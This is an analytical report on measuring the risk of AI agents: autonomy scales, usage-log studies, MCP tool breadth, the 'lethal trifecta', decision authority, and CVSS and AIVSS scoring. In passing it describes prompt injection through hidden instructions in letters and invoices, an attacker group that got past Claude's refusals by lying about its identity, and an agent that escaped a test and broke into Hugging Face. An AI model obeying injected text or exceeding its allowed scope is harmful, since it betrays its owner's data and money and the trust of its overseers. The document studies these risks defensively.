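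A deployed agent's capacity is how many actions it can take in an hour and how many copies its owner can afford to run. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) puts the AI costs of some ARTEX campaigns at up to $1,500. Thirty campaigns at that price would cost an attacker $45,000 but would not require thirty teams of hackers. Capacity therefore most directly affects the number of targets.

The danger that comes from speed depends on the defender as well as on the agent and the operation. A company that always responded within ten minutes would interrupt operation B in its fourth step. To judge how much speed mattered, an analyst would need to know the agent's capacity and when the attack began, reached its goal and met a response.

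An operation can also be slow even if its agent is fast. If B's agent had to wait thirty minutes for a person to approve each step, ten steps would take five and a half hours instead of thirty minutes. Defenders who responded after four hours would catch the agent while it was still waiting for permission to move to other machines.

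## Degree of autonomy

Degree of autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a human directing or approving its steps. An agent that drafts an email and waits for its user to send it has less autonomy than one that sends the same email itself. Waiting for approval slows an agent down, but it also gives a person the chance to reject its next step. Premise 2 relies partly on differences in autonomy.

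### Three awkward cases

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as the developer's decision about how much to involve the user. Capability is how well an agent performs a task, so a developer can change one without changing the other. For example, if a company lets a very capable model run its accounts but requires a person to approve each payment, the agent would have low autonomy under this definition.

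A definition of autonomy should give a sensible rating even to a script that contains no AI, such as one that deletes every file older than 90 days, every night, without asking for confirmation. Definitions disagree about what that rating should be. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", which would make the script highly autonomous. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) quotes a different definition from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge. By that definition the script has no autonomy, because it relies entirely on what its designer knew.

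They disagree about whether direction given in advance counts. The script's author directed every step before it ran. For judging danger, it makes more sense to count only the direction people give while the agent is running, since that is when they can still stop a mistake. By that measure, the script has high autonomy. Its goal complexity is low because it pursues one simple goal and never has to break it into parts. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe factory robots as autonomous but without agency.

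The last case is a clerk who approves all of an agent's requests without reading them. The agent has little autonomy by design, but in effect it acts alone. Some measures don't capture this difference. Lassiter and Bent describe an intervention rate, which is the number of human interventions, including approvals and corrections, divided by the number of steps. If the clerk approves 100 steps out of 100, the rate is 1 whether or not he reads them.

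A highly autonomous system can also be supervised. An engineer might watch the file-deleting script's log every night, ready to switch it off, even though the script never prompts anyone for input.

### Levels borrowed from cars

The most familiar scale of autonomy is for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At Levels 1 and 2, which SAE International calls "Driver Support Systems", the car helps a driver who must stay engaged. From Level 3 the car does all the driving, though at Level 3 a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, provided the car stays within specified conditions, such as certain roads or weather. A Level 5 car can drive itself in all conditions.

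*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to agents in general, mostly by replacing driving with "tasks". An A.1 system can do a single task by itself. An A.3 system can do most tasks but needs a person's input on critical decisions, and an A.4 system can do all tasks in certain circumstances. An A.5 system can do everything without oversight, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider undesirable unless the system is contained, limited and reliably aligned with what people want.

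Feng and colleagues' scale, like SAE's driving levels, describes what is left for a person to do, but it isn't based on SAE's. It deliberately leaves out factors such as where the system can operate, which is the only difference between SAE's Levels 4 and 5. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five of their levels with the same model, tools and computer, and the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

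| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the report | Example from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search terms while the user plans and does the research | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, shares the work and lets the user take over at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Does most of the work, but asks the user which topics to explore | Gemini Deep Research |
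| L4 | Approver | Chooses a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it | Devin |
| L5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report; the user can only read the log or switch the agent off | The AI Scientist |

Chan and colleagues don't use levels. They list four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- *underspecification*, meaning that the system can reach a goal without being told how;
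- *directness of impact*, meaning that it affects the world without a human in between;
- *goal-directedness*, meaning that it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective;
- *long-term planning*, meaning that its decisions depend on one another over time.

Chan and colleagues consider autonomy closest to directness of impact, though it overlaps with their other three characteristics of agency. A search engine and an agent that writes a literature review both deal with research papers, but the agent chooses which papers to read and how to combine them. Chan and colleagues would call it more agentic on several of the four characteristics, while a single scale would show only that it ranks higher.

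Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also think that autonomy alone is not enough to describe an agent, so they rate each system on three further scales. Efficacy is how much the system can change its environment and how much that environment matters. Goal complexity is how elaborate its goals can be, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. AlphaGo gets A.3 for autonomy but only 1 out of 5 for efficacy, because it can only affect a game of Go. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools also gets A.3 for autonomy, but 3 for efficacy. The four scales together describe an agent better than any single number.

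The efficacy scale fits hackers' agents poorly, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide environments into simulated ones, physical ones and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people. An agent that copies a company's customer records fits none of these, because the records are real but not physical and the agent acts on them directly.

### Where the scales disagree

The table applies the two sets of levels to three agents. The first, an example from Feng and colleagues, can only call a calculator but runs constantly in the background without supervision. The second is the agent that GTG-1002 used for espionage. The third is a Waymo self-driving car, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated themselves.

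| Agent | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended calculator agent | A.1 | L5 |
| GTG-1002's agent | A.3 | L4 |
| Waymo's car | A.4 | L4 or L5 |

The calculator agent ranks near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale because it can do only one task, but at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale because it does that task without involving anyone.

SAE's levels of driving automation avoid this problem because a car's task is always driving, so the more of it the car does, the less is left for the driver. An agent's task can be anything from adding up numbers to robbing a bank, so how much the agent can do doesn't determine how much it involves people.

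Waymo's rating depends on who counts as the user. The car sometimes requests help from the company's remote staff. If they count as users, they are approvers and the car is at L4. But Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the passenger. If the passenger has no part in the driving, L5 fits better.

Converting one scale into the other doesn't work well either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 commercial agents, treats A.3 as equivalent to L2. This was probably good enough for setting the minimum level a product needed to be included. In GTG-1002, however, the human operators mostly reviewed Claude's work and approved the next step, which is much closer to L4. The conversion would make them collaborators who shared the planning and the work.

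A single product can also cover several levels. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent anywhere from L2 to L4. They place HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, at L1 to L3 while a user sets up an agent and at L5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers. Feng and colleagues say that an L5 agent must have an emergency off switch, but Breeze was one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so a switch may exist.

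### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. The developer would submit the agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. The certifier would then run its own tests. A certificate would cover only a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

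One proposed way to find an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". A tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent on some tasks without help. If the agent passes, it is at L5. If it fails, the tester helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent passes.

This method makes an agent's autonomy level depend on its capability again. An incompetent agent that never asks for help and deletes the wrong files would fail the unaided round, so it couldn't get L5, even though it would run without any involvement from its owner. Raising the pass mark could also lower a good agent's level without any change to its design. The tester would do better to record separately how often the agent asks for help and how often it succeeds.

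A certificate could still help a hospital or bank that wanted to know whether an agent would pause before doing something important. It would help less against attackers, because they are unlikely to have their agents certified. GTG-1002 built its own framework around Claude Code, so a certificate for the ordinary product would not have covered what the group ran.

Feng and colleagues also give an example of how little one level of autonomy may matter. Some AI companies treat an agent's ability to earn money by itself as a warning sign. If an L5 agent can do this and an L4 agent can do it after one click from its user, the risks are similar.

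### Inspecting the code

Researchers can estimate an agent's autonomy without running it by reading the code around the model. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes, the actions it could take and the environment it ran in, concerned its possible impact. The other three concerned oversight, and covered how freely its agents interacted, how it involved people and how well people could see what it was doing.

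Some attributes correspond to particular settings, such as the one in AutoGen that lets a developer choose whether an agent consults a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the higher autonomy rating for human involvement because at least some of their agents never consulted anyone. Eight could take the widest range of actions. None got the highest rating for being hard to observe, because all of them kept logs or showed users what was happening.

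The researchers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for the range of actions, partly because developers can add their own tools in ways that are hard to spot. Ten applications from one framework are also too few to say much about agents in general.

Code inspection requires few resources, and investigators could inspect a copy of an attack framework such as ARTEX without letting it attack anybody. But inspection shows only how much autonomy the developer allowed. AutoGen's strictest setting prompts a person for input after every step, but a developer can have the agent continue after a delay if nobody answers. The code is the same whether or not the user is there to answer, so inspecting it can't show whether anyone supervised the agent.

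Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on what the agent is about to do. A rating of "consults the user" isn't enough to determine which agent is more autonomous.

### Measuring autonomy from usage logs

Usage logs record what people did with an agent after its release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds. Logs from Claude Code include whole sessions, so they show how long the agent worked and when its user intervened. Logs from Anthropic's public API cover many more kinds of agent, but the company could analyse only individual tool calls and couldn't link them into sessions.

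Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in Claude Code before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic notes that the growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

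Time is a rough measure of autonomy because it makes a faster agent look less autonomous. Anthropic sells a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute stretch of work to 18 minutes without changing how much freedom the user gives Claude.

In the same logs, new users let Claude act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used the product about ten times. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

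That is plausible, but experienced users may also have been giving Claude harder work, which needs more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The study did not test whether approvals or interruptions caught mistakes, so it only weakly supports Anthropic's advice that governments should not require approval for every action. Anthropic sells agents, so that advice would also serve its commercial interests.

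Judging from the API logs, agents often seem to have more autonomy when their goals are more complex, though complexity and autonomy are different things. People were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The true figures may be lower, because Anthropic used Claude to judge whether a person was involved, and Claude sometimes reported involvement where there was none.

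Claude also rated 998,481 of these tool calls from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for risk, where risk meant how much harm could follow if something went wrong. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| What the agents were doing | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks on whether systems were working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
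| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking software | 8.0 | 6.0 |

Some of these actions were probably simulations, including many of the thefts. Still, the table shows that people give agents a lot of freedom in work where little can go wrong and less in some work where a mistake could hurt someone. Ranking these groups by autonomy alone would put routine system checks far above handling sodium.

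These scores measure how bad a mistake would be, so they do not show whether autonomy makes accidents more likely.

### Does more autonomy mean more danger?

There is a good reason to expect that it does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that people can give an agent more autonomy only by directing or overseeing it less, and every check they remove is a lost chance to catch a mistake. For example, if the insurer's agent that closed 4,000 genuine claims had stopped for a review after every 50, a careful manager could have caught the problem at the first review, with at most 50 claims to reopen.

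*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of this argument. It divides agents into five levels of autonomy and describes new security risks at each one. But agents at higher levels also gain memory, planning, more tools and the ability to revise their own strategies. Attackers can only poison an agent's memory if it has one, for example, and this is true whether or not the agent asks for approval. The survey gives good reasons to worry about more powerful agents, but it can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effects of these other capabilities.

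Also, removing a check is dangerous only if the check worked. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, ten of which could cause serious damage. At each of those ten, it has an independent 10% chance of making a serious mistake. A reviewer who reads a request carefully catches 90% of these mistakes.

| Review | Requests for approval | Chance that at least one serious mistake gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65% |
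| Reads all 100 requests carefully | 100 | 10% |
| Approves all 100 unread | 100 | 65% |
| Reads the first 20, including two dangerous steps, and approves the rest unread | 100 | 58% |
| Reads carefully; the agent asks only about the ten dangerous steps | 10 | 10% |

An agent that asks for approval ten times is more autonomous than one that asks a hundred times, but it is much safer if a hundred requests would make its reviewer stop reading them. It has to know which ten steps are dangerous, and Feng and colleagues consider that an unsolved problem. The insurer's agent would probably have missed the danger of closing a claim, because it closed claims every day.

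None of these studies measured how often people approve requests without reading them. Feng and colleagues raise the problem for L4 agents but have no data on it. Until someone measures it, a log full of approvals is poor evidence that an agent was under control.

Adding a human check could also raise the danger in some cases. Feng and colleagues suggest that users may introduce errors the agent would have avoided when the information is too complex for them to follow.

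### When the attacker is the human in the loop

All of this assumes that the person approving the steps wants to prevent harm. GTG-1002's operators wanted the break-ins and thefts they approved. Their reviews protected the victims only by slowing the attack, and may also have made it more effective, since the operators could discard passwords that Claude had invented and might otherwise have wasted more time on.

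More autonomy helps an attacker mainly by saving labour. Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002 are consistent with a human spending as much as ten minutes reviewing each hour of Claude's work, or as little as two minutes reviewing every four hours. At the first rate, one operator could keep seven such agents busy, and at the second, about 120.

So an attacker can reach a large number of targets well before an agent becomes fully autonomous. CrowdStrike's account of VAPOR PANDA's lone operator and more than 200 targets fits this pattern. Removing the reviews altogether would have saved GTG-1002 at most a seventh of the combined time for work and reviews. The change from typing every command to approving a few decisions matters much more to the number of targets than the change from a few approvals to none, although each may look like a single step up a scale. (Reviews cost more if the operator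 is asleep when the agent asks.)

Replacing people with agents may remove another check, because a member of a criminal gang can refuse to attack a hospital or can report the gang to the police. Claude can refuse too, but GTG-1002 got around that by lying about who it was.

Autonomy matters in the more usual way when an agent does something nobody in charge of it wanted. For example, one agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Requiring a person's approval before the agent contacted any outside system might have prevented the break-in, if the agent couldn't get around the requirement and the person read the request.

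### What else a prediction needs

For a single step by an agent, a simple model is:

expected harm = chance that the step is harmful × damage if it goes ahead × chance that nobody stops it.

An agent's level of autonomy helps estimate only the last of these, and only partly. An analyst would also need to know how often reviewers catch harmful steps, and whether they are trying to prevent harm at all. If the agent belongs to an attacker, the victim's defenders are the people most likely to stop it, so their response time matters more than how often the agent consults its owner.

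The chance that a step is harmful depends on the owner's intent and the agent's reliability. At the same level of autonomy, greater capability can lower the danger when the owner is honest, because the agent makes fewer mistakes, or raise it when the owner is a thief, because the agent is more likely to succeed.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach and whether anyone can undo its actions. A script that deletes old files every night is equally autonomous wherever it runs. On a test machine it frees up some disk space, but on a server that holds a company's only copy of its records, it could destroy the business.

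## Breadth of tools and authority to decide

An agent's tool breadth is the range of tools and systems it can reach. Its decision authority is the set of decisions it may make and carry out without approval. An agent can have much of one and little of the other, and its degree of autonomy doesn't determine either. These four imaginary agents work for the same bank.

| Agent | Tools | When it stops for a person | What it may decide alone |
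|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent | Fifty, all read-only | Never; it works through the night | What to read |
| Payments agent | One, which pays invoices | Never | Any payment up to $10,000 |
| Supervised payments agent | The same one | Before every payment | Nothing |
| Buying assistant | Two, for messages and orders | After nearly every message, to discuss tactics | Whether to accept an offer of up to $20,000 |

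The research agent has by far the most tools but can't spend any money. The buying assistant has little autonomy, since it consults someone throughout the day, but it can commit the bank to more spending in one decision than any of the other agents can.

### 177,000 tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), written at AISI, is the largest study of what agents can access. It covers tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. Developers publish these tools in bundles called servers. One server might let an agent search for concert tickets, and another might let it control a web browser.

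Stein searched GitHub, where developers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools, Stein had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, or about nine each. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with Claude 81% of the time.

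Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, perception tools 51% and reasoning tools 13%. But between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, mainly because developers adopted general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer.

That rise is good evidence that developers increasingly give agents the means to change things, but weaker evidence of what agents do. Stein could see that a server had been downloaded, but not whether an agent ever called its tools. The study also counts each download as one use of every tool on the server, so each download of a browser server with twenty action tools adds twenty to the action total, even if the owner only wants an agent to read web pages. Download figures existed for about a fifth of the servers, and Stein warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out.

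Stein also estimated the stakes of each action tool by matching it to an occupation and using an American survey in which workers rated the consequences of their decisions. Most action tools matched medium-stakes jobs such as computer administration, though finance had an unusually large number of high-stakes tools. An occupation is a rough guide to a tool's stakes. For example, the medical tools in the data process images and don't prescribe drugs.

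The number of servers that can make payments grew 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold, so payment servers seem to have grown at roughly the same rate as tools overall.

### Why the number of tools misleads

One argument for counting tools is that an agent can use the result of one tool in another, so the number of combinations matters, and it grows faster than the number of tools. A set of *n* tools contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five tools give 10 pairs and fifty give 1,225, so ten times as many tools give over 120 times as many pairs.

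Most of those pairs are harmless, however. An agent that can check the weather and convert currencies is no more dangerous than one that can do either. A few combinations matter a great deal, and the best known is the "lethal trifecta", which the programmer Simon Willison named. An agent has it, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, if it combines:

- access to private data;
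- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written;
- a way to send data out.

The combination is dangerous because language models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell their owner's instructions from a stranger's. The insurer's agent that emailed a customer's file to a fraudster had all three elements, and the theft required each of them. The fraudster would have had no way to instruct the agent if it couldn't read letters, and nothing to steal if it couldn't look up customers.

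Even counting pairs of tools is the wrong measure, because this danger requires three abilities together. Suppose an agent has fifty tools, of which five read private data, four read untrusted content, three can send data out and 38 do none of these. Of the 19,600 possible sets of three tools, 60 (5 × 4 × 3) complete the trifecta. Removing the three tools that can send data out would eliminate all 60 sets and still leave 47 tools, while removing the 38 unrelated tools would leave all 60 sets among only twelve tools.

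Counting pairs of tools can also make an agent look safer than it is. An agent with a single tool that runs any command on a computer has no pairs, but it can do most of what an agent with fifty narrower tools can do. The total also depends on how tools are packaged. Willison describes an MCP server for GitHub that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes, so anyone who installed that one product had the whole trifecta.

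Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of weakness, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The companies fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. The list shows that the weakness was common, but gives little indication of how often criminals used it. He also distrusts filters advertised as stopping 95% of such attacks. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

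The trifecta covers little besides data theft. The bank's payments agent has no private data worth stealing, but a forged invoice with hidden instructions could still make it pay the wrong person. That attack requires only untrusted content and a tool that moves money. The agent that closed 4,000 genuine insurance claims did so without any attacker. An analyst who judges agents by their combinations of tools has to know in advance which combinations are dangerous, much as the creator of an attack graph has to know a network's weaknesses.

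### What an agent may decide

Decision authority has at least four parts: what the agent may commit its owner to, whether anyone can reverse its acts, whose identity it uses and whether it can delegate. The framework in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) deals with all four, though under separate risks. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote it for the country's industry department. The framework covers agents that interact inside one organisation, between organisations that have agreed on rules, and on the open internet.

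On commitments, Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation define which actions are consequential, such as purchases above a certain value, and require a person to review them. But a limit on each purchase doesn't limit the total. An agent that can spend up to $500 at a time without review, and makes 1,000 purchases a day, can spend $500,000 a day without review. The framework mentions limits on cumulative spending, but only as a way to contain agents that copy themselves. They seem at least as useful for an ordinary purchasing agent.

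Whether anyone can reverse an act often depends on who else has relied on it. If the payments agent records an invoice under the wrong heading, the bank can correct its own books. If the agent orders furniture and the supplier ships it, the bank needs the cooperation of the supplier or a court. Reid and colleagues call this "cross-boundary irreversibility" and propose a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. The period helps only if somebody checks the deal before it ends, so a bank that checks its orders at the end of each month gains little from a 24-hour period. Even when an act can be reversed, doing so can take a lot of work. The insurer's staff spent weeks working out which claims to reopen.

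An agent's identity determines what it can access and whether anyone can trace its actions. If it logs in as the finance director, it can do whatever the finance director can. If five agents share one account, the records may not show which of them made a payment or on whose behalf. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and permissions, linked to a named person who is responsible for it.

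Delegation can let an agent get around the other limits. Suppose the bank's research agent can send messages to its payments agent, which makes any payment another agent requests. The research agent still has fifty read-only tools, but it can now move money. Security specialists call the payments agent a "confused deputy" because it uses its own authority for an agent that has none. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, since developers don't generally train them to question whether a request is authorised. They recommend narrowing permissions each time an agent hands on a task, and checking authority again at every sensitive step. They also warn that an agent may keep running after somebody shuts down the agent that started it.

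Much of this is prediction. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian companies and others in the industry, and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents across different parts of the business. Their framework also lists risks and possible controls without grading them, so it can't show that one agent has more authority than another. Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy are graded, but an agent that asks its user to approve a $10 purchase and one that asks about a $10 million purchase could both be at L4. An organisation choosing controls will probably find the ungraded list more useful, but an analyst comparing two incidents would need figures such as the spending limit and the time available to cancel.

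These differences support premise 3, that operations with the same techniques can differ in expected harm. If attackers use the same hidden instruction to hijack two payments agents, one with a limit of $500 and the other with a limit of $50,000, the techniques are identical but the possible loss per payment differs a hundredfold. But an intruder who steals a finance director's password can also do more than one who steals a clerk's, and ATT&CK has the same entry for using either account. Differences in authority are therefore a good reason to expect ranking failures, with or without AI. They support premise 4, that agents tend to be more dangerous than people for the same list of techniques, only if organisations give agents more authority than they give the people who would otherwise do the work.

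### Authority granted and authority used

An agent may do more than its owner currently allows. In an imaginary case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. A few days into the negotiation, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company's only recourse is then the marketplace's dispute process.

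The new limit failed because it relied on the agent to look it up. An ordering system that compared every order with the current limit would have rejected this one. The same policy sentence, "the agent may spend up to $10,000", can describe both arrangements. Real agents have also gone well beyond what anyone allowed, including the one that broke into Hugging Face.

Perhaps more often, an agent uses much less authority than it has. Suppose the insurer's agent can open 100,000 customer files but opens only 50 a day, and each leaked file costs the insurer $10. The agent's ordinary work exposes the insurer to a loss of $500 a day, but a hijacker who copied every file the agent can open would cause a loss of $1 million. The authority an agent uses is a better guide to the risk of accidents in routine work than to the risk of hijacking, which depends more on the authority it holds.

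Stein's download figures measure neither quantity. Anthropic's logs of Claude Code come closer, because they record approvals and interruptions, but outsiders can't inspect them.

### What outsiders can find out

Most outsiders have to rely on what companies publish about their agents. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents, as they stood at the end of 2025. They did not test the agents. They invited the companies to correct the entries, but received substantive comments for only four agents. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety.

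The documents usually show what kinds of action a product can take. Browser agents click and type on web pages, command-line agents edit files and run commands, and many business agents update customer records. But 20 of the 30 products support MCP, so their users can connect tools the developer has never seen. Documentation for these products can't list everything a particular customer's agent can reach.

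An agent's authority to decide is even harder to determine from outside. Staufer and colleagues found that some command-line agents ask before sensitive operations such as editing files, while some browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments. ChatGPT Agent asks its user before checking out of an online shop. Perplexity's Comet browser carries on once it has started. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but the business that sets up an agent can change this, so an outsider can't tell from the documentation what a given business chose.

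Defaults also change. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for three of its subscription plans. In this mode the software, rather than the user, decides whether most actions may go ahead. A December 2025 description of Claude Code's approval rules could therefore be wrong even for a customer who has never changed the settings.

Ten of the 30 products show detailed records of what the agent did, while twelve offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they reach a limit. The detailed records go to the user, so a shop that receives an order from an agent can't see them, and often can't tell that it is dealing with an agent. Only seven products publish stable identifiers that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent goes furthest by signing its requests cryptographically. The signature lets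 a shop confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not how much the customer allowed it to spend.

Attackers don't publish documentation for their agents. But once an agent is inside a network, much of what it can do depends on the accounts it has stolen, and the victim can look up what permissions those accounts had.

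## Severity scores for vulnerabilities and incidents

When the insurer's agent emailed a customer's file to a fraudster, a severity score could have applied to the flaw, the incident or the agent itself. The flaw is that the agent follows instructions that strangers hide in letters. The incident is the loss of one file, which cost the insurer about $10. The agent can open 100,000 files and send emails without asking anyone.

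The realised harm was $10, but the potential harm was $1 million because the fraudster could have asked for every file. An incident has both kinds of harm, while an unexploited flaw has only potential harm. To interpret a score of 9 out of 10, the reader therefore needs to know whether it describes a flaw or an incident and which kind of harm it measures.

### What CVSS rates

Security teams usually score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. FIRST, an American non-profit that supports incident-response teams, maintains it. An analyst answers fixed questions about how hard the flaw is to exploit, such as whether the attacker needs an account or a user's help. Other questions cover the damage to the vulnerable system and any others affected.

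The answers produce a Base score, which is the same whether the flaw is on a test machine or a hospital's server, and whether the attacker is a person or an agent. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that this score measures severity and warns against using it alone to assess risk. An organisation can adjust the score for its own systems and for whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Public databases typically provide only the Base score, so each organisation has to make those adjustments itself.

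The scores come from expert opinion. The possible answers combine in about 15 million ways, so FIRST sorted the combinations into 270 groups and asked experts which groups were more severe. It turned their judgments into a ranking with Elo, the method that ranks chess players by the results of their games. Five people then marked where "critical", "high" and "medium" should begin, and FIRST averaged their choices. A score of 8 therefore means that experts tend to consider a flaw worse than one that scores 4, but it isn't necessarily twice as harmful. FIRST doesn't describe checking the ranking against victims' losses.

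CVSS has a supplemental field, Automatable, that bears on the number of targets, but supplemental fields don't change the score. A flaw that an agent can exploit at 200 companies in an afternoon therefore scores the same as an otherwise alike flaw that needs patient work at each company.

### Scoring two flaws together

CVSS rates flaws one at a time, but FIRST's guidance also lets an analyst score a chain, in which an attacker uses one flaw to reach another. The analyst lists each flaw with its own score and includes another score for the chain. The chain's score generally reflects how easy it is to exploit the first flaw and how much damage the last one does.

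Suppose one flaw lets anybody on the internet run code on a server, but with so few rights that the code can do little damage. It scores 6.9 (Medium). A second flaw gives full control of the server, but only to somebody who can already run code there. It scores 8.5 (High). Together, the two flaws give anybody on the internet full control, which scores 9.3 (Critical).

A company that fixed only its Critical flaws would leave both of these unfixed unless somebody had noticed the chain. A company with 200 known flaws has 19,900 pairs to consider, and whether a pair can be chained often depends on how the company has set up its network, which a public database doesn't record. The chained score is useful once an analyst has found the chain, but finding it requires something like an attack graph. AISI's tests on Zero Energy suggest that agents are getting good at finding such chains on their own.

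### How AIVSS adds the agent

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it according to the kind of agent that has the flaw. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*), and the security company Spektion still listed it as current in mid-2026.

An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors. They are its autonomy, its tools, how far ordinary language controls it, its use of context, its unpredictability, how hard its decisions are to trace, its memory, its ability to change identity, its work with other agents and its ability to modify itself. The formula, in simplified notation, is:

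AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F* / 10) × *E*] × *M*

- *C* is the CVSS score.
- *F* is the sum of the ten factors.
- *E* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if nobody knows of one. The default is 0.97.
- *M* is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong. The default is 1.

In the formula, the agent's factors raise the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The table applies the formula to the insurer's agent, assuming a CVSS score of 6.0 for the flaw and the default values of *E* and *M*.

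| Version of the insurer's agent | *F* | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every email | 3.5 | 7.4 | High |
| The same agent sends emails alone | 4.5 | 7.7 | High |
| It also has powerful tools, long-term memory and other agents to direct | 9.0 | 9.5 | Critical |

Full autonomy adds only 0.4 points, because it is one of ten equally weighted factors. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so the first two agents get the same priority. That seems wrong, because if a reviewer catches 90% of the emails that shouldn't go out, approval prevents 90% of the losses from this kind of theft.

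An assessor could also count the approvals as partial protection, which would lower the first agent's score from 7.4 to 6.1, or Medium. This gives a more sensible ranking, but it counts the same approvals twice, once as low autonomy and once as a protection. The choice of *M* can also outweigh every other factor. With strong protections, the maximum score is 6.7, so even the worst flaw in the most powerful agent can't be rated above Medium.

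OWASP calls an agent's abilities a "force multiplier" for a flaw, but its AIVSS formula, like Anthropic's ARiES, adds points instead of multiplying. A flaw that does no damage scores 0 in CVSS, but AIVSS would give it 8.7 if an assessor entered it for an agent with *F* = 9.

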